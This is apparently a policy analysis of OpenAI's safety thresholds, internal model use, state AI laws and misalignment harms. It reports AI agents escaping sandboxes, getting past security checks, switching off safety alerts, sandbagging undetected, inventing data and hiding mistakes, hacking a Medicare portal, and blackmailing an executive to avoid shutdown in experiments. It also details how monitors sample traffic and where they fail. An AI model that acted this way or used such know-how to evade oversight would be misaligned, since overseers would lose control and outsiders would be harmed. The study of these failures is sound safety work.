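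The evidence for Astra's alignment comes from tests of its behaviour. In one test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra still received flags for serious misbehaviour, about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

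The evidence that monitoring works is weaker for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from telling the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke rules less often overall, but a model that behaves better can still be harder to check.

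So the Critical level was a ceiling only until OpenAI wrote down what would satisfy it. The company wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result within four weeks of first suspecting that Astra might be Critical. *Path to Astra* lists the safeguards but doesn't say how low a refusal rate, or how slow an alert, would have kept the model back. The threshold now covers a misaligned Astra only to the extent that alignment training, monitoring and isolation are effective. OpenAI did require these safeguards at Critical, and its framework says the approach at that level must be robust to both malicious people and misalignment. But they are separate safeguards written for the model, which a single threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

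### The rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework. It plans to combine its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. It gave no date for a new version, and two weeks later it judged Astra by the April 2025 definition of Critical. The layered protections and safety cases it described on 18 November seem to be part of the same effort.

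If the new version makes the February note official, High cyber capability alone will not require misalignment safeguards. OpenAI will also have to find that the model has long-range autonomy, so how it treats inconclusive autonomy tests will matter as much as how it defines autonomy. Its account of Astra already fits this approach. The system card says the framework requires safeguards for internal deployment because of Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously", although the April 2025 text requires them at Critical whether or not the model has long-range autonomy.

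The August monitoring rules, by contrast, apply to all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same mistake could happen under the new rules, since OpenAI still has to decide which models are as capable as Sol.

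## Whether the rules apply before a model is released

Rules that start at release can work against human misuse, but a misaligned model can act before then. Suppose a company trains a model from January to April, lets its staff use it from May and releases it in September. Safeguards that start in September would be in place before nearly any outside criminal could use the model, but a misaligned model would already have had eight months to do harm.

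The model may also have fewer restraints in those months than at any later time. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, testers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the protections of the public product. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the danger resembles a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

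Staff use is also widespread. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex use within OpenAI was "nearly universal". According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at customer prices, in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

Misuse can also happen before release. Transformer gives the example of an employee who gets a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. OpenAI's security controls, which start during development, are meant to prevent such theft.

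### When the companies' duties begin

In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model at High needs safeguards before deployment, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. The difference in timing makes sense for misuse, because an existing route becomes more dangerous when more people can take it, which happens at release. But a misaligned model at High could take the same route while it is still in testing.

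The table shows the duties for a model with dangerous cyber ability.

| Stage | Who could misuse the model | Could a misaligned model act? | Duties at High | Duties at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Staff and thieves | Yes, if it has tools | Security controls | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards, then apply them |
| Limited staff use | Staff and thieves | Yes | Security controls | Same |
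| Large-scale staff use | Staff and thieves | Yes | Security controls and misalignment safeguards | Same |
| Public release | Anyone with access | Yes | Security controls and misuse safeguards | Same |

For a High model, the gap is in the first two rows. The number of employees using a model is a fair measure of misuse risk, because any of them might misuse it, but a poor measure of misalignment risk, because a single copy with passwords to sensitive systems could do serious damage.

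OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers less of the period before release. It defines systemic risk to include harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But its procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use, where the risk comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". They would presumably cover an agent that broke out of its sandbox, but might not cover one that wiped a database using passwords its user had given it, because that agent wouldn't have bypassed any oversight.

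The same document is also vague about what happens if staff are already using a model when OpenAI finds its risk too high. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with too much remaining risk, and it may approve one with acceptable risk for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)". This implies that staff use depends on approval, but the passage doesn't commit OpenAI to withdrawing a model from its staff.

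Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings leaves less of a gap in coverage before release, at least on paper. A setting can be high-stakes well before release, for instance when staff let a model change the code that trains its successor, so a duty based on the setting need not depend on release. As of 2025, Google DeepMind also kept its misalignment levels separate from its misuse levels.

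Both companies test models during development as well as before launch. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this as a general move away from relying on a final check. METR had already found that company policies commonly schedule testing before deployment, during training and afterwards. But committing to test a model during training does not commit a company to restrain it at that stage. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, so a company that tests early can still have an accident during the test.

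### What the laws require for internal use

Three American states have passed safety laws for the most capable models, and all three laws mention internal use. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. According to Transformer, the two have nearly identical text on internal use. A developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, and must review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

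| Law | What the developer must write | Who checks it | What the developer need not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Its approach to internal-use risk, and regular reports on that risk | The state's emergency services office reads the reports | That its safeguards meet a minimum standard |
| New York, RAISE Act | Its approach to internal-use risk | The Department of Financial Services, which may issue more detailed rules | The same, unless those rules add a standard |
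| Illinois, SB 315 | A safety plan | Outside auditors, from January 2028 | That the plan is a good one |

California's reports are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but companies opposed the requirement and legislators dropped it. One AI science adviser in the emergency services office reviews the reports. If a report is alarming, the adviser can alert the Attorney General, but neither the office nor the governor can order the company to stop using the model.

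The word "extensively" creates the same difficulty as OpenAI's "large-scale". A company that gives a new model to a few dozen researchers could argue that it hasn't yet used the model extensively, so the review isn't due.

The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it for a safety framework and a public summary. OpenAI's governance framework is its public summary, and the full version is meant for the EU's AI Office. In the summary, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. This goes further than describing its approach, because someone could later find the argument wrong. But OpenAI still judges for itself what is acceptable, with advice from its own Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate". The procedures cover internal use only in some cases, so a model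 in training may need no such argument.

### Whether the laws should demand more

Critics say these laws require paperwork rather than safety. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in them requires safety practices to meet "any minimum bar for quality". He also objects that the California reports are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has written a careful analysis or only offered reassurances.

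The duty to report incidents is also weak. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 would seemingly not have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three laws. If he is right, a company could lose control of a model during testing, and the model could harm another company, without these laws requiring a report.

Transformer calls the oversight "strictly voluntary", which is slightly too strong, because California can fine developers that break their own published plans. The state can also sue, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that it had sued OpenAI. The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company and perhaps deter others, but it comes after the event, and the critics want someone to be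 able to object beforehand.

The case for light rules is that nobody yet knows what good practice looks like. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, agrees that internal use will become a more serious problem, and puts his hopes in measurement, monitoring, "an engineering mentality, and transparency". The UK's AISI observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but it doesn't seek to mandate requirements. It wants to work out best practice with companies first, and that practice could later become formal standards.

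This argument has some merit. A law written in early 2026 might have required a fixed set of tests before staff use, and OpenAI's experience, described in the next part of this section, suggests a dangerous model could have passed them. Strict rules are also expensive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's tighter security for research has already caused significant costs and delays.

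However, this is mainly an argument against a law that prescribes particular tests. A law could instead require a company to present evidence of its choice to a competent outsider before continuing. OpenAI itself supports part of this idea, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone outside the company should be able to reject the documentation.

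### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff in 2026 shows what can go wrong during internal use, which the rules barely cover. It was built to work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff were given access to the model.

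OpenAI's existing tests had missed two kinds of failure. The model kept trying when it met an obstacle, whereas earlier models would stop and go back to the user. In an internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the exercise's public instructions asked for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, found one, and posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and several later record-breaking entries in the same competition built on the idea. This leak was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't undo it.

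In the other failure, the model reached a forbidden result through steps that could each look acceptable. While working on a problem, it noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A security check blocked its first attempt. The model then found a way past the check and openly told its user it was doing so. Controls that approve or block one action at a time are badly suited to catching such a sequence.

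OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, because its models had become worse at this as tasks went on.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

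The low-severity examples are still somewhat worrying. In one, the model connected to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to connect to other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The second case caused no harm, but that seems to have been due as much to luck as to the safeguards.

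OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought it a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this hurt its own research. That seems fair, and because no law required the pause, it is also some evidence for light rules. But Transformer calculates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and notes that in the meantime the company publicised the model's work in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour.

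The case is awkward for capability thresholds because OpenAI acted on what the model had done, and its account of the pause doesn't mention a threshold. Access was limited, so OpenAI's duty for large-scale internal deployment probably didn't apply either. Running the ordinary tests earlier, when staff began using the model, wouldn't have helped because those tests had missed the problem. OpenAI similarly says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and concludes that testing must be combined with limited access, close monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.

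### OpenAI's protections at each stage

In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally "also grow" as the models become more capable. Its account of 18 November 2026 divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move from one to the next. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, lists four layers of protection: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring and response. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages.

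| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandboxed environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Whatever staff allow, which can include the internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers allow | Alignment and system-level controls |

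At the research stage, OpenAI cuts whole computing clusters off from the internet and isolates each workload. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape, but admits it can't guarantee a more capable model won't succeed.

OpenAI gave the details of the monitoring in an earlier publication, dated 29 October. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model uses tools. It also monitors all internal use of Codex. Classifiers check the model's internal activity, and a reviewing model reads whatever they flag. An investigating agent can then go through the full history and decide whether to alert a person.

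OpenAI isn't sure that the classifiers can recognise kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't seen before, so it also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the reviewer. This sample is more likely to catch repeated misbehaviour than a single act. If the classifiers miss an act, the reviewer has a 5% chance of seeing it. If the model does it 14 times and each occasion is sampled independently, the reviewer has about a 51% chance of seeing it at least once. That chance reaches 90% at 45 occasions.

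OpenAI has published times for two incidents, including the July intrusion, which it had not monitored at the time. When it replayed the recorded activity, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the recorded timeline, that is more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI reports that no independent party has published a check of the replay. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this incident, so the replay doesn't measure how the system would handle an unfamiliar one.

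The September incident is better evidence because it was real. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, which let the team investigate while the run was still going. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) is more critical of the fact that the run was still going. The automatic shutdown had failed, and the model continued for two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

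In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, every job has an identification number, and the servers that run the model check that number before producing output. Once someone or something orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the servers refuse every request.

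If this had worked in September and the reviewer had ordered a stop immediately, the model would have lost its ability to act about 19 minutes after reaching the internet instead of about two hours and 45 minutes. Detection and review take up nearly all of those 19 minutes, so the 35-second figure is a poor guide to how long a misbehaving model would be able to act. OpenAI says the system also pauses a job automatically when monitors find that a model has reached the live internet, which would remove the wait for a person.

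CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job may keep running without the model. A program the model had already written and started would presumably continue too. OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

### How much of the objection this answers

OpenAI's new practice answers most of the objection about timing. Its protections now start in training and don't depend on how many employees use a model. Staff use has its own safety review, and OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. In September the company had called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the approved ones are probably less rigorous than safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

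Staff use remains the weak point. During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet and doesn't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. After the safety review, staff can connect the same model to the internet and to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI then depends much more on alignment and monitoring. Safety therefore depends on the review being right about the model's behaviour, and the case of the long-running model had already shown that pre-deployment tests can be wrong.

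Monitoring has also failed at this stage. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI's agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal system meant to detect misbehaviour while working on two internal coding tasks. No outsiders were affected, but OpenAI said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. If they do, alignment and monitoring, which are supposed to back each other up, could fail together, because a misaligned model would also be defeating the monitoring.

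These protections are also largely voluntary. The November account describes OpenAI's current practices and is separate from the framework the company uses to comply with California law. That framework still covers internal use in only some cases. OpenAI could relax its monitoring of training runs without breaking a promise in the framework, and its announcement doesn't commit other developers to similar monitoring.

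Outside checks on internal use have only just begun. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) explains that independent testers have mostly examined models from outside the company, before release, even though the risk depends on how companies use and control them internally. It recommends giving assessors access similar to an employee's, with continuous work and detailed public reports at least quarterly.

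On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company. Among other things, it will assess the claim that OpenAI's models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo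 may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions.

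## Harms a misaligned model could cause without weapons-grade abilities

Starting safeguards earlier doesn't change which abilities a threshold covers. A cyber threshold concerns break-ins, and a biology threshold concerns weapons. If an employer gives a model the password to the payroll system, the model can misuse the system without breaking in.

Three kinds of harm fall outside these thresholds. A model could abuse access it has already been given, it could quietly damage safety research, or people could gradually hand over decisions and money to AI systems with the wrong aims. A model doesn't need a secret plan for much of this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) that models often take the easiest route despite their instructions. They might fabricate research results or misuse sensitive data, then lie about it.

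### How each harm would happen

Abuse of access resembles a crime by an employee.

1. A company gives a model its email, files and payment system so that the model can do office work.
2. The model meets an obstacle, or learns something that conflicts with what it is trying to do.
3. It uses a permission it already has. It might threaten to reveal a secret from someone's mail, pay an invented supplier, send a file outside the company or delete records.
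4. By the time anyone checks, the money or the file has gone.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model in a government agency can pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a disloyal official, and that agencies' insider-threat programmes have not yet adapted.

Minor versions of these harms have already happened. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI made public in September 2026, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian report, adds details. Some agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open each other's files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public website. Another model, looking for revenue figures, tried access keys that people had left exposed in public code. One key worked but didn't lead to the figures,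 so the model invented them and claimed they came from the website it had been asked about. Nobody had given the model that key, and using it took very little skill.

Quiet damage to safety research would take longer and need more skill.

1. Staff ask a model to write training data, summarise experiments or choose the software that will monitor other models.
2. The model does part of the work badly, or reports a result it didn't get.
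3. The error looks ordinary, and a busy team accepts it.
4. The company relies on that work when it trains or releases its next model.
5. The next model has a flaw, or its monitor has a blind spot, and nobody knows to look for it.

OpenAI has seen something like the second step. On long tasks, its models write summaries so they can continue the work later. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes. In one, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These models were covering up poor work, and nothing suggests that they were trying to damage research, but a research team that relied on the invented values would still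 be misled.

In a gradual handover, people would authorise every step.

1. An organisation asks a model for advice, and a person decides.
2. The advice is good and checking it is slow, so approval becomes a formality.
3. The organisation lets the model decide, and gives it a budget.
4. Competitors do the same, and the staff who knew how to do the work leave.
5. If the model's aims turn out to differ from the organisation's, taking the decisions back is very expensive or no longer possible.

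The early steps match Redwood Research's expectation that companies will give more capable models wider permissions and check them less. The later steps are conjecture, and no laboratory test could confirm them, because they depend on how whole organisations behave over years.

| Harm | Abilities the model needs | Weapons or cyber threshold it must cross | Closest entry in OpenAI's April 2025 framework |
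|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of access | Using office software; for blackmail, knowing what someone fears | None | None |
| Quiet damage to research | Skill at AI research, and making a bad result look ordinary | None | AI self-improvement, which has thresholds, and undermining safeguards, which has none |
| Gradual handover | Being useful enough that people stop checking | None | None |

A model that could cause these harms might also be above a cyber threshold, because abilities tend to improve together. The safeguards for that threshold might then help, but only by coincidence.

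### What the experiments found

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on abuse of access, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model ran a company's email and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose him if he went ahead. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) notes that the highest rates reached 96%.

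The models didn't need to hack anything because they already had access to the email. OpenAI didn't treat any model as High in cyber until the following February, so its models in the study were below that threshold, yet some still blackmailed the executive. This is good evidence that the harm doesn't depend on the abilities that cyber thresholds measure.

The experiment is poor evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office, because the researchers deliberately left the model few choices besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test, so it might behave better when it thinks people are watching. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed, so runs in which it suspected a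 test may have differed in other ways too.

Experiments like this often remove protections that a customer would have. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as self-preservation and for the ability to undermine oversight. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), the companies disabled some of the safeguards outside the models. The results therefore describe the models alone, and a monitored product might do less harm.

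Newer models do much better on the original scenarios. In June 2026, Cooper and Velásquez used two of these scenarios to test whether a prompt reduced misbehaviour by making a model list the people affected by a decision, and what it didn't know, before deciding. The models mostly refused to do the harmful thing with or without the prompt. The improvement may be real, but the scenarios had been public for a year, so developers could have trained against them and models could have learned to recognise them. Cooper and Velásquez want harder, less widely known scenarios.

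The UK's AISI tested for quiet damage to research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, at work inside Anthropic. They gave research tasks to four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In each task, the model had to change, improve or monitor an AI model's behaviour. The researchers varied four things:

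- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself
- the method, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the model was working on itself or on a different model
- whether it worked alone or with a user.

They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people who read a sample of them judged every one a false alarm. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work outright, including research that would reduce a model's autonomy. Refusals could slow safety research down, but they are far less dangerous than sabotage because the researchers know the work hasn't been done.

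Souly and colleagues tried to make the test realistic, and no model could reliably tell ordinary programming tasks run through their simulation from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage tasks were easier to recognise as tests. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Some of this suspicion comes from the task itself, because a request to reduce a model's self-preservation sounds like a test. The researchers point out that models would probably be just as suspicious if companies gave them such tasks in earnest, so the test could still be a fair guide to how they would behave.

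They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of not being caught. A clean result doesn't rule out rare sabotage either. If testers saw none in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper bound is about three divided by the number of runs). A model that did a million research tasks at that rate would sabotage about 10,000 of them.

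A contrived scenario is therefore better evidence that a behaviour can happen than that it won't. One clear case of blackmail proves that a model can do it and will in some circumstances, while a hundred refusals show much less. Short experiments also can't test a gradual handover. CSIS notes that some behaviours appear only over time, when a model has long-term goals or deals with the same people repeatedly.

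Monitoring real use gives a better idea of how often models misbehave. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, a newsletter summary of OpenAI's own findings, reports that the company reviewed tens of millions of sessions in which its coding agents worked for staff. OpenAI found that the most common problems, such as getting round restrictions and deceiving users, each affected less than 1% of traffic, and it had seen scheming and sabotage only in artificial tests. These findings predate July 2026 and OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had switched off safety alerts.

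### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during a task that wasn't designed to tempt it. OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicine. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying this happened "during an internal evaluation". The agent went to a portal that researchers use for aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks".

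Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

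The intrusion took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, in a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare saw the message about a day and a half later.

OpenAI's High level for cyber includes automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The incident is some evidence of that ability, because making someone else's server run your commands without a password is a serious kind of intrusion. But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a legacy system, and breaking into one weak target doesn't show that a model could break into well-defended ones.

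News reports on the incident don't name the model, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had already rated it High. The rating might not have mattered, because at High the April 2025 framework requires misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, and this agent was in an evaluation. The cyber threshold probably didn't oblige OpenAI to watch for this behaviour. OpenAI found it while searching for past misbehaviour by its models after the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

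The harm was also far below what the thresholds are meant to prevent. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Australian law against computer intrusion sets no minimum level of harm, and a government taskforce is considering whether the agent's actions involved a crime.

The case supports only part of the objection to existing thresholds. A misaligned model harmed an outsider, and no threshold seems to have helped prevent or detect the harm. But the model hacked the portal, so the case doesn't show that a model can do harm without any cyber ability. The model also lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, which might have stopped it.

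The early official account may also have understated what the agent did. In September, Marles said that the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared to have been "entirely normal". Information Age reported in December that the agent had first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, whose website was one of the three.

### What OpenAI's framework leaves out

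OpenAI accepts in its April 2025 framework that severe harm could come from outside the three areas for which it sets thresholds. It lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a research area. A model with this ability could survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, and obtain the resources to maintain itself and grow. It could also commit crimes that together cause severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". For instance, a model might rent servers, pay for them with money from small online frauds, and move its copies whenever a provider closed an account. The definition applies whether someone has told the model to do this or it acts "at its own initiative".

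The "without also" clause is needed only if some severe harms remain after those covered by other thresholds are excluded. This is true even if, as a defender of existing thresholds could argue, OpenAI only wants to avoid counting the same danger twice, since the cyber threshold already applies to a replicating model that also hacks. OpenAI concedes only that such harm is possible and doesn't claim that any model can cause it. It plans to respond by turning the research area into a tracked category with its own thresholds.

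OpenAI makes an area a tracked category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

The three harms in this section would probably do as follows.

| Test | Abuse of access | Quiet damage to research | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Measurable | The ability is, the tendency much less so | Poorly | No |
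| Severe | Only if many copies do it | Only through a later model | Yes, if it happens |
| Net new | Yes, because the actor is a frontier model | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually | Depends on when someone finds it | Only at the end |

The requirement to measure the ability is the main reason slow harms are excluded. A slow harm can still pass the fifth test if nobody can undo it. OpenAI has used the test this way, giving "potentially irremediable" risk as one reason for tracking AI self-improvement. A gradual handover is harder to fit, because people could reverse it for years, and by the time they couldn't, a threshold would come too late to help.

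OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. It said persuasion didn't meet the criteria and many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". One could say the same of a gradual handover of decisions, since the people handing them over are the ones who can stop. But blackmailers and fraudsters also rely on persuasion.

The tests seem sensible for choosing which dangers suit a threshold, because a threshold for something nobody can measure would be useless. But they don't show that the excluded dangers are minor, so it would be a mistake to treat the tracked areas as a complete list of what matters. OpenAI doesn't claim the excluded dangers are minor, and says its other safety work addresses many harms below the severe level.

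### Replies from defenders of existing thresholds

Any single incident of this kind, including the Medicare case, would fall well short of a catastrophe. Leaks or fraud would have to happen an enormous number of times to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If each affected organisation lost $1 million, a model would have to harm 200,000 of them to cause $200 billion of damage. A human fraudster couldn't do that, but a model with millions of users might, because every copy has the same flaws. Somebody would almost certainly notice deleted records or missing money long before the total got that high. Leaked data could stay hidden for longer, so detection is a weaker safeguard against leaks.

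OpenAI also has some protection against customers' agents abusing their access. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for software developers, OpenAI checks whether agents are following their users' instructions when they transfer sensitive data or make destructive changes. The check runs alongside the agent's work without holding up each action, so it may stop a conversation only after some damage. It can also miss problems, and OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. OpenAI introduced such monitoring for Astra partly because the model had reached the Critical cyber level, so a cyber threshold can lead to safeguards against harms that it doesn't describe. A model with the same access but less hacking skill might not get those safeguards.

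Another reply is that any path from these smaller harms to a catastrophe would eventually require dangerous abilities, and so cross a threshold. Redwood Research gives this some support, since it thinks even a model that has escaped its developer's control would have to be very capable to take over. The reply works well for abuse of access, because a model that steals money to pay for a pandemic still has to make the pathogen or find people who can.

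Relying on a later capability threshold works badly for damage to safety research, because the threshold depends on that research. If a model has corrupted the test meant to detect dangerous hacking ability, its successor could cross the threshold without anyone knowing. Redwood thinks a capable model could sabotage research without escaping, while deployed as its company intended. AI companies already use models to check other models, as Anthropic did when it searched test transcripts for signs of deliberate underperformance.

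The reply doesn't work well for a gradual handover either, because capability thresholds measure what a model can do, not its authority. The head of an electricity company can shut down a power station without knowing how to hack it. A model in the same position could do the same, even if it scored badly on a cyber test.

Defenders can also point to thresholds for automated AI research. A model good enough to sabotage research subtly is probably good at research, so a research threshold could take effect at about the right time. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, its first released model at that level. thezvi reports that OpenAI increased monitoring and checked the model's alignment, which is more than the April 2025 framework lists for that level. He doubts that these steps would be enough "if it mattered most".

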